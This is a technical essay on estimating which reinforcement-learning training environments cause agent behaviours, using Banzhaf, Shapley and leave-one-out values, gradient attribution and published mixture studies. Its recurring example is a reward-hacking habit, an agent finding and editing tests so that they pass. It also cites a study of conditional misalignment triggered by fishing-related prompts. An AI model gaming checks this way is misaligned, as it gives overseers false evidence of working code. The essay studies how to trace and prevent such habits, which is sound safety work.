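How to reallocate the training steps of an excluded environment depends on the decision the values will inform. A developer deciding whether to license an environment, who would otherwise train for less time, should let the run get shorter. If the compute budget is fixed and the developer is deciding how to spend it, the remaining environments should share the steps. Using filler tasks instead keeps both the length of the run and each environment's share constant, which makes it the cleanest way to find the cause of a behaviour. But the values then depend on the filler, which may itself affect the behaviour.

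Shorter runs also save compute. The 49 runs on random halves would use about as much compute as 25 full-length runs. The 212 leave-one-out runs would use the equivalent of 196, because nearly all of them train on nine or ten environments.

Holding the amount of training constant across subsets requires choosing a unit, such as rollouts or compute. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents on five environments, allowing up to 30 turns per rollout in a household where the agent explores rooms and up to 5 in a question-answering environment with search results. A hundred household rollouts can therefore take six times as many turns as a hundred question-answering rollouts. If a subset leaves out an environment, giving its rollouts to the remaining environments changes the total compute, while giving them its compute changes the number of rollouts.

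### From half of the environments to all of them

Comparing all ten environments with nine matters most for the real mixture, but this comparison gets only 1/512 of the Banzhaf weight. An environment's Banzhaf value can therefore differ from the effect of dropping it from the full mixture, even with unlimited runs.

The most obvious reason an environment's Banzhaf value can differ from the effect of dropping it is overlap, as with picture sources A and B. If either of two environments is enough to teach the habit, both have high Banzhaf values, but dropping just one changes nothing. Budget rules can also create a difference, as they did for X.

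Including each environment with a higher probability $w$ brings the subsets closer to the full mixture. The number of runs needed for a 4-point effect rises from 49 to 77 at $w = 0.8$ and to 136 at $w = 0.9$, still well below the 212 needed for leave-one-out. A developer who expects to drop one or two environments should probably accept the extra runs at $w = 0.8$.

Another option is to keep the random halves and compare the regression's prediction for a model trained on all ten environments with the average score from five such runs. This check reliably catches only large errors. With 48 runs on subsets and σ = 5, the difference between the predicted and measured scores has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the prediction would have to be off by about 9 points for an 80 percent chance of detection.

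### Smaller models and shorter runs

If 49 runs of the real model are too expensive, the developer can use a smaller model as a proxy. Researchers routinely do this when choosing pretraining data. *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (2024) describes DoReMi, which sets the proportions of different kinds of text using models 30 times smaller than the target. Another method in the survey assumes that small and large models rank data mixtures in the same order.

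That assumption is riskier in reinforcement learning, because a model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. An environment that is too hard for the small model will have almost no effect on it but may be the most influential one for the large model. An environment that the large model has already mastered could have little effect on it but a large effect on the small model. The small model may also be unable to carry out the behaviour, since editing tests, for example, requires finding them first.

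Shorter runs of the real model avoid these problems but can miss behaviours that spread late. Suppose a behaviour starts at 0.1 percent of attempts and its rate doubles every ten steps, or every nine if a particular environment is included. After 40 steps, the rate is 1.6 percent without the environment and 2.2 percent with it, a difference no experiment of reasonable size would detect against 5 percentage points of noise. After 80 steps, if growth has not levelled off, the rates are 26 percent without it and 47 percent with it.

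A proxy model can still show that an environment can produce a behaviour, so it is useful for choosing which environments to investigate. It can't rule an environment out or show how large the effect will be in the real model. Training both models on the same eight or ten subsets would give some idea of whether their scores are correlated, although noise in both sets of scores would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

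### The nearest existing work

No published study seems to have computed Banzhaf values for reinforcement learning environments. The closest work uses different players, a different kind of training or a different way of averaging.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, used reinforcement learning to train a 2-billion-parameter model on five sets of image questions, each with its own automatic reward. They trained it on each set alone, on all five together, and on every combination of four. They then added some mixtures with unequal proportions, fitted a quadratic function to the scores, and used it to predict the best proportions. On benchmarks outside the training data, the model trained on the best mixture was on average 5.24 percent more accurate than the one trained on equal proportions.

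Liang and colleagues' initial runs are almost a valuation, but they omit all 20 combinations of two or three data sets, which dominate the Banzhaf value for five players. Liang and colleagues also report using a single fixed seed, so seed noise could account for some of the differences between mixtures. They planned to compare models after 2,000 steps, but a run stopped early if it used up one of its data sets. Two of the five sets have fewer than 2,000 examples, so runs on those sets alone must have been shorter than the others.

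*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* values nine sources of preference data. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Exact Shapley values would normally take 511 training runs, one for every non-empty coalition. Tamine and four co-authors trained only nine models, one per source, and reconstructed the rest with the formula

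$$\text{score}_S(y) = \log p_0(y) + \sum_{i \in S}\log\frac{p_i(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to a prompt, and $p_i(y)$ is the same probability for the model trained on source $i$ alone. If training were perfect, each source would change the relative log-probabilities of two responses by the same amount regardless of what the model had learned before, so the changes would add up. To get a coalition's utility, the researchers took 16 prepared responses to each test prompt, picked the one with the highest score, and graded it with a separate reward model.

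They tested the shortcut against real training on coalitions of three, six and nine sources, with four language models. They first trained the same coalition with three seeds and measured how much the results differed, which they call the *retraining floor*. The reconstructed scores differed from the trained models' scores by at most twice this floor. Training on the sources in a different order also changed the scores by at most twice the floor.

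A retraining floor is worth copying when valuing environments, because it shows how large a difference has to be to stand out from retraining noise. But the floor in this study applies to scores for individual responses, and the published Shapley values have no uncertainty intervals. The shortcut also limits how much noise can average out, because all 512 utilities come from nine trained models. An unlucky training run on one source affects all 256 coalitions that contain that source.

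The formula itself probably doesn't carry over to environments, because it relies on a fixed set of responses, which reinforcement learning does not have. It also only ranks existing responses, so it can't produce the long sequence of actions in which an agent might edit a test.

Developers who train a separate model for each domain and then combine the models may have a similar shortcut. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the makers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash did this, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained on several domains at once. A coalition could then be a combination of its members' models, so ten training runs would cover every coalition. The values would describe this way of building a model, and they would have the same problem with shared noise.

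*Action Shapley* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2026) applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning, extending an idea from *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The players are recordings of a computer system, such as a day of processor usage under one configuration. The recordings are used to train a *world model*, a learned simulator in which an agent practises, and the utility is the agent's total reward. Each of the five case studies has between 5 and 15 recordings.

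To save compute, the algorithm starts with the largest coalitions and works down until an agent fails to reach its goal. In the experiments, it stopped after a single failure, so with noisy training, one unlucky run could end the search and even make a recording look indispensable. The published values also lack uncertainty intervals.

The values were useful for choosing data. In the data centre cooling study, an agent trained on the highest-valued recordings scored −119, compared with −211 for the lowest-valued and −205 for all 12 recordings. Across the four studies with enough options to compare, 170 of 1,200 random selections beat the selection based on Shapley values. Most of these were in the Kubernetes study (125 of 750) and the database study (31 of 100).

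The Banzhaf experiment closest in size is a supervised one in *DUPRE* (2025), with eight data owners. *DUPRE* trains on some coalitions of owners and predicts the utilities of the rest. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf values from its best predictor had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the actual values, so about 24 of the 28 pairs of owners were in the right order. A predictor given only which owners took part scored 0.66, so also comparing the owners' data helped little. For environments, the regression on membership is probably good enough.

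### Attribution inside a single run

Other researchers avoid retraining by using the gradients from one training run. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the example's score depends on how closely that direction matches the one that would improve a chosen target.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, derived Shapley values this way. At each update, they consider how the loss on a validation example would have changed if only some of the examples in the batch had contributed. For a small update, the total reduction in loss due to training example $z$ is approximately

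$$\phi(z) \approx \sum_t \eta_t\; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(v)$$

where $g_t(z)$ and $g_t(v)$ are the gradients of the loss on $z$ and on the validation example $v$ at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and the sum covers the updates that used $z$. In a test on GPT-2, this approximation to the change from a single update was generally off by less than 10 percent, and a more detailed one that includes interactions between pairs of examples by less than 4 percent.

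The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal here. In the simpler approximation, the effects of the examples are additive, so every semivalue gives the same result. When the approximation also includes interactions between pairs of examples, Shapley and Banzhaf still agree, because both average over subsets in which any other given example appears half of the time.

The method removes an example from one update at a time and then continues with the parameters from the actual run, so it does not show what would have happened if the example had been missing from the start. This is a bigger limitation in reinforcement learning, where a missing rollout would also have changed later rollouts.

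*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by scoring rollout data only within a single round of PPO, an algorithm that alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the model. Removing the data with the most harmful scores let agents match ordinary training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds on standard benchmarks. The harmful data often had wrong estimates of whether an action was better or worse than average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted as measures of what would have happened without the data.

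*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed the influence of a sample over several rounds. In a simulated lunar landing, some samples that looked harmful within their own round helped in the long run. The study also removed groups of samples, retrained for two rounds, and compared the observed effects with the predicted ones. The Spearman correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for scores that ignore later training. Noise in the retrained models may partly explain why the correlations were low. They are too low for ranking individual samples, but filtering with the scores still reduced the number of rollouts needed to reach a given performance by 43 percent on average.

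*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied a similar filter to language models, discarding attempts that pushed the model away from a set of human-preferred solutions. The share of exactly correct answers was 3 to 13 points higher than with ordinary PPO in all 15 combinations of model and test in the main results. The standard errors come from five runs of the trained model, so they probably reflect evaluation noise but not differences between training seeds.

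A developer could add up the scores of each environment's rollouts and get ten values from a single run, but those values would explain only that run. If only 40 percent of runs pick up a habit, a run that never did so contains no updates that taught it, so its gradients would not identify the environment responsible. Averaging over several seeds would help, but the result would still be a sum of small effects during runs on the full mixture. None of these papers checks such a sum against the effect of removing a whole environment.

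Gradient scores are better suited to questions about a particular model. Suppose a finished agent edits tests and the developer wants to know which environments taught it to do so. Retraining on other subsets would produce different agents, some of which might never edit tests. With gradient scores from the original run, the developer can identify the rollouts that reinforced the habit, provided they saved the rollouts and enough checkpoints. The environments that produced those rollouts are then good candidates for the confirmation runs.

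## Behaviours that need several environments at once

The 49-run plan assumes that an environment adds the same amount whichever others it is combined with, but a habit may depend on several environments together. Suppose an agent edits tests only if it has learned in one environment to search a project for its test files and been rewarded in another whenever the tests pass. Neither environment produces the habit alone, and removing either one prevents it.

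### All needed or any one enough

Take a behaviour that is either present, with utility 1, or absent, with utility 0. It depends on $k$ particular environments, and the others make no difference. In one extreme case it appears only if all $k$ are in the subset. In the opposite case any one of the $k$ is enough. Each of the $k$ environments then has these values:

| $k$ | Leave-one-out, all needed | Leave-one-out, any one enough | Shapley, both cases | Banzhaf, both cases |
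|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |

When a behaviour needs all $k$ environments, adding one of them matters only if the other $k-1$ are already present. Leave-one-out removes one environment from the full set, so the others are always present. The Banzhaf value includes each of the others independently with probability $1/2$, so all of them are present with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. The Shapley value adds environments in a random order, so the others are all present only if this one comes last of the $k$, which has probability $1/k$. Marichal and Mathonet give general formulas that lead to the same figures.

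If any one of the $k$ environments is enough to produce the behaviour, an environment contributes only when the others are all absent (for the Banzhaf value) or when it comes first of the $k$ (for the Shapley value). These events are as likely as the corresponding ones when all $k$ are needed, so both values are the same in the two cases and can't show whether the environments work only together or can replace each other.

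The Shapley values of the $k$ environments add up to 1, by efficiency. Their Banzhaf values add up to $k/2^{k-1}$, which is only 0.31 for five environments. If a behaviour that needs five environments appears in 20 percent of rollouts on the full mixture, the Banzhaf values total about 6 percentage points, and the other 14 or so are not assigned to any environment.

Wang and Jia's safety margin doesn't cover these effects. It requires one player to beat the other at every coalition size, but in subsets with fewer than $k$ members, a needed environment does no better than an irrelevant one.

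### The best inclusion probability

The weighted Banzhaf value includes each environment with probability $w$, so a larger $w$ makes the partners more likely to be present. The calculation below is derived from earlier formulas and is not a theorem from the papers. It assumes equal seed noise in every run and ignores variation between coalitions.

Suppose the joint effect has size $\delta$. When all $k$ environments are needed, each has the value $\delta w^{k-1}$. With $m$ runs and Li and Yu's version of MSR, seed noise adds a variance of $\sigma^2/(m\,w(1-w))$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

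$$\frac{\left(\delta w^{k-1}\right)^2}{\sigma^2/(m\,w(1-w))} = m\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\; w^{2k-1}(1-w)$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $(2k-1)/w = 1/(1-w)$, so the best choice is

$$w = \frac{2k-1}{2k}$$

The best $w$ is 0.5 for a single environment, 0.75 for two, 0.83 for three and 0.9 for five. Raising $w$ puts the partner environments together in more runs but leaves fewer runs without the environment being valued, and above the best $w$ the second effect outweighs the first.

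When any one of the $k$ environments is enough, the value is $\delta(1-w)^{k-1}$. The squared ratio is then proportional to $(1-w)^{2k-1}w$, which is largest at $w = 1/(2k)$, or 0.17 for three environments and 0.1 for five. A single batch of runs can't detect both kinds of effect well. These optima depend on the shape of the effect, whereas Li and Yu's $w^*$ depends on how noise differs between coalitions.

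### Where leave-one-out catches up

The next table gives the number of runs required to detect, with 80 percent power, a 4-point joint effect that needs all $k$ environments. As in the 49-run example, there are ten environments and σ is 5 points.

| $k$ | Banzhaf | Best $w$ | $w = 0.8$ | Leave-one-out, best allocation | Shapley, permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 77 | 212 | 245 |
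| 2 | 196 | 116 | 120 | 212 | 980 |
| 3 | 784 | 183 | 187 | 212 | 2,205 |
| 5 | 12,544 | 316 | 456 | 212 | 6,125 |

Leave-one-out needs the same number of runs however many environments the behaviour depends on, because dropping any one of them removes the whole effect. The Banzhaf value needs four times as many runs for each additional environment, so leave-one-out needs fewer runs than Banzhaf once the behaviour depends on three environments. Permutation sampling needs fewer runs than Banzhaf starting at five. The sample-reusing Shapley estimator from *One Sample Fits All* needs about as many runs as Banzhaf at three environments and clearly fewer at four.

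Developers rarely know $k$ in advance, and $w = 0.8$ is a good compromise when they don't. It is nearly optimal for behaviours that need two or three environments, and for those that need one or five, it takes under 60 percent more runs than the best $w$. However, it is very poor at detecting environments that can substitute for each other. If either of two environments is enough to produce the behaviour, detecting a 4-point effect takes about 1,900 runs at $w = 0.8$, compared with 196 for the Banzhaf value.

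Variation between coalitions can safely be ignored for a 4-point effect, because it adds at most 4 to a seed variance of 25. For a 20-point effect, it can add up to 100. Regression removes the additive part of this extra variance, but the table's figures are still too optimistic for effects this large.

### Effects that build up gradually

In practice, the effect probably builds up more gradually as environments are added. Suppose a habit starts at 0.1 percent of rollouts, and each of five environments multiplies its odds by five. The rate is then 0.5 percent with one environment, 2.4 with two, 11 with three, 38 with four and 76 with all five. Removing one environment from the full set lowers the rate by 37 points, and that environment's Banzhaf value is 13 points, about a third of the drop. If the habit appeared only when all five were present, the Banzhaf value would be a sixteenth of the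 drop.

On the log-odds scale this example has no joint effect, since every environment adds the same amount to every subset. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point with a model that gets a test example right only if it has seen more than half of a group of related training examples. If the training subsets usually include most of the group, removing one example rarely changes the result, and the effect of removing many can be exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects. With a smoother threshold and a log-odds scale, the effects add up exactly.

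*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* gives some reason to expect additivity on such a scale, but its proof covers only perfect training on preference data. Log-odds are also hard to use here because a behaviour that needs several environments never appears after training on many of the subsets.

### What a value near zero means

An environment with a Banzhaf value near zero makes little difference on average when about half of the others are present, but it may still be harmful in the full mixture.

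With 48 runs and σ at 5 points, an estimate of zero is compatible with an effect of up to 2.9 points if the environment produces the effect alone. If it needs other environments to produce the effect, the limit doubles with each one, to about 6 points with one, 12 with two and 47 with four.

The runs may not include the combination of environments that produces a behaviour. If a behaviour needs five particular environments, a random half of the environments has a 1 in 32 chance of containing all five. With 24 random subsets and their complements, there is about a one in five chance that no run contains all five. The behaviour would then never appear during the valuation, although it appears whenever the developer trains on the full mixture.

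Opposite effects can also cancel. If an environment raises the rate of test editing by 4 points when a certain partner environment is present and lowers it by 4 points when the partner is absent, its Banzhaf value is zero, and more training runs will not change that.

The test tasks may also miss the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a case from supervised training in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 recipes. Between 10 and 30 percent were harmful fish recipes, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. In the paper's example with 20 percent harmful recipes, the model looked well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. A valuation that used only the standard questions could give the harmful recipes a value near zero at any $w$.

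The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether dropping an environment would stop a habit can compare the full mixture with and without it. If the joint effect is 20 points, one run with the environment and one without it detect the effect with about 80 percent power, provided σ is known. Deciding whether to reuse the environment in another mixture is harder, because that mixture may contain environments that interact with it and were not among the original ten.

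### Checks that reuse the same runs

The check that needs the least compute is again to compare the regression's prediction for the full set with the average of five runs on that set. The regression predicts only half of the joint effect for a habit that needs three environments, and 19 percent for one that needs five. If the joint effect is 20 points, the prediction falls short by 10 points for three environments and 16 for five. Both gaps are larger than about 9 points, the smallest gap this check can reliably detect.

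Another check is how badly the regression fits. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the error of the best additive fit equals the combined size of all the interactions. In a noisy valuation, the residual variance therefore estimates $\sigma^2$ plus the interactions, while repeated runs on the same subsets estimate $\sigma^2$ alone. A 20-point effect that needs three environments doubles the residual variance from 25 to 50. With 48 subset runs, a standard test would detect the doubling only about a third of the time with one repeat on each of ten subsets, and about half of the time with 20 repeats. The repeats should cover several subsets, since noise that varies between subsets could otherwise look like an interaction.

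Complementary pairs allow a slightly better version of the test. If contributions are additive, the scores of a subset and its complement have the same expected total for every pair, because each environment is in exactly one of the two runs. Extra variation in these totals comes from interactions. In the three-environment example, the total is 20 points higher whenever all three are in the same run. This raises the variance of the totals from 50 to 125, and with ten repeats the test would detect the interaction just under half the time.

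A full regression needs many runs when there are many players. Saunshi and colleagues instead compare the outputs of models trained on overlapping subsets. How their similarity changes with the overlap shows how much of the output is additive, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of players. In their test on 1,000 examples, interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the mean squared output in almost half the cases. For ten environments, the full regression is simpler.

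If one of these checks suggests an interaction, the developer can look for the pair responsible. The *pairwise term* for environments $i$ and $j$ is the average over all subsets $S$ of the others of

$$U(S \cup \{i,j\}) - U(S \cup i) - U(S \cup j) + U(S)$$

A positive term means the two environments reinforce each other, and a negative one means they partly replace each other. To estimate the term, the developer divides the existing runs into four groups by which of the two environments they included. Each group has about $m/4$ runs, so seed noise gives the estimate a variance of $16\sigma^2/m$, four times that of a single Banzhaf value. Detecting a 4-point term therefore takes 196 runs, compared with 49 for a Banzhaf value of the same size.

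Ten environments form 45 pairs. Testing them all with a 5 percent chance of any false alarm raises the number of runs needed to about 420. With only 48 runs, a regression can't fit all 45 pair terms alongside the ten single values. Choosing a few pairs beforehand is more realistic, such as pairing an environment that teaches file search with one that has a weak verifier.

A second batch of runs at a high $w$ takes more compute but is easier to interpret. If contributions are additive, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves every value unchanged. Otherwise, an environment's value is multiplied by 1.6 for each partner it needs and by 0.4 for each substitute that is sufficient on its own. For the 20-point habit that needs five environments, each environment's value rises from 1.25 points to 8.2. With 48 runs in the second batch, the standard error is about 2.8 points, including the variation between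 subsets that a regression can't remove.

### Mixtures that behaved unlike their parts

Published experiments show some large joint effects, although they measure test scores rather than habits like test editing. The clearest is in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, where Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on maths, logic puzzles, code and mixtures of them. Here are its average scores on two coding tests. The last score is calculated from the overall average and the scores in the other two domains.

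| Training data | none | Maths | Puzzles | Code | Maths, puzzles | Maths, code | Puzzles, code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 67.5 | 64.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 44.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 |

Maths alone lowered the score by 3 points and puzzles alone raised it by 4, but together they lowered it by 23. Adding code to the mixture removed this drop. The drop therefore occurred only when maths and puzzles were present and code was absent, which fits neither of the extreme cases.

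These eight scores are enough to calculate exact values for the three domains:

| Domain | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −1.2 | −5.7 | −7.5 |
| Puzzles | −1.4 | −2.2 | −4.0 |
| Code | 28.7 | 14.1 | 12.4 |

Maths and puzzles look almost harmless under leave-one-out, because the code data protects the model whenever either is removed. Their Banzhaf values show more clearly that both can do harm, which would be useful to someone who might later drop the code data. A joint effect can thus be easier to see in half-sized mixtures than in the full one.

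Format may explain part of the drop. The maths and puzzle mixture used the maths training settings, which differ from those for puzzles alone. Li and colleagues also found that the wrong prompt template could reduce a puzzle-trained model's score on one coding test from 52 to 3 percent. They don't report the spread between seeds, but a 23-point drop is much larger than the seed noise measured so far in most broad benchmarks.

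In one case from the same study, mixing prevented harm. Training on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, cut the coding score by 38 points. Training on another set of maths problems cut it by 7, and training on both cut it by only 3. CountDown's Banzhaf value in this two-player game is −17, yet removing it from the pair would lower the coding score by almost 4 points.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, found a similar effect on tool use. Training a 4-billion-parameter model only to follow instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points. Training on a mixture of five domains, with 19 percent instruction following and 12 percent tool use, raised the score by 7.4 points. The mixed run may have avoided the harm partly because it included less instruction-following data.

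Training on a mixture can beat training on any one of its parts without there being a joint effect. In the same study, a larger model trained on all five domains scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2026, a maths contest, than one trained only on maths. Science training also improved maths scores on its own, so the separate gains may have added up.

*To Mix or To Merge* reports a loss that is harder to explain by adding up the effects of each domain. Its models judged whether their own answers were correct after reading the full reasoning. The starting model scored 83.3 on average, and the five models trained on single domains scored between 77.0 and 91.1. If their gains and losses were additive, a mixed model trained on all five domains should have scored about 75, but it scored 58.1. On instruction following, the mixed model scored 27.5, while the lowest-scoring single-domain model scored 61.6.

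Merging the weights of the five separate models gave an average of 82.3, so the loss seems to come from training on the domains together. But the mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and the others 400, so longer training may also have contributed. The study has no runs on two, three or four domains, so it can't show which combination caused the loss.
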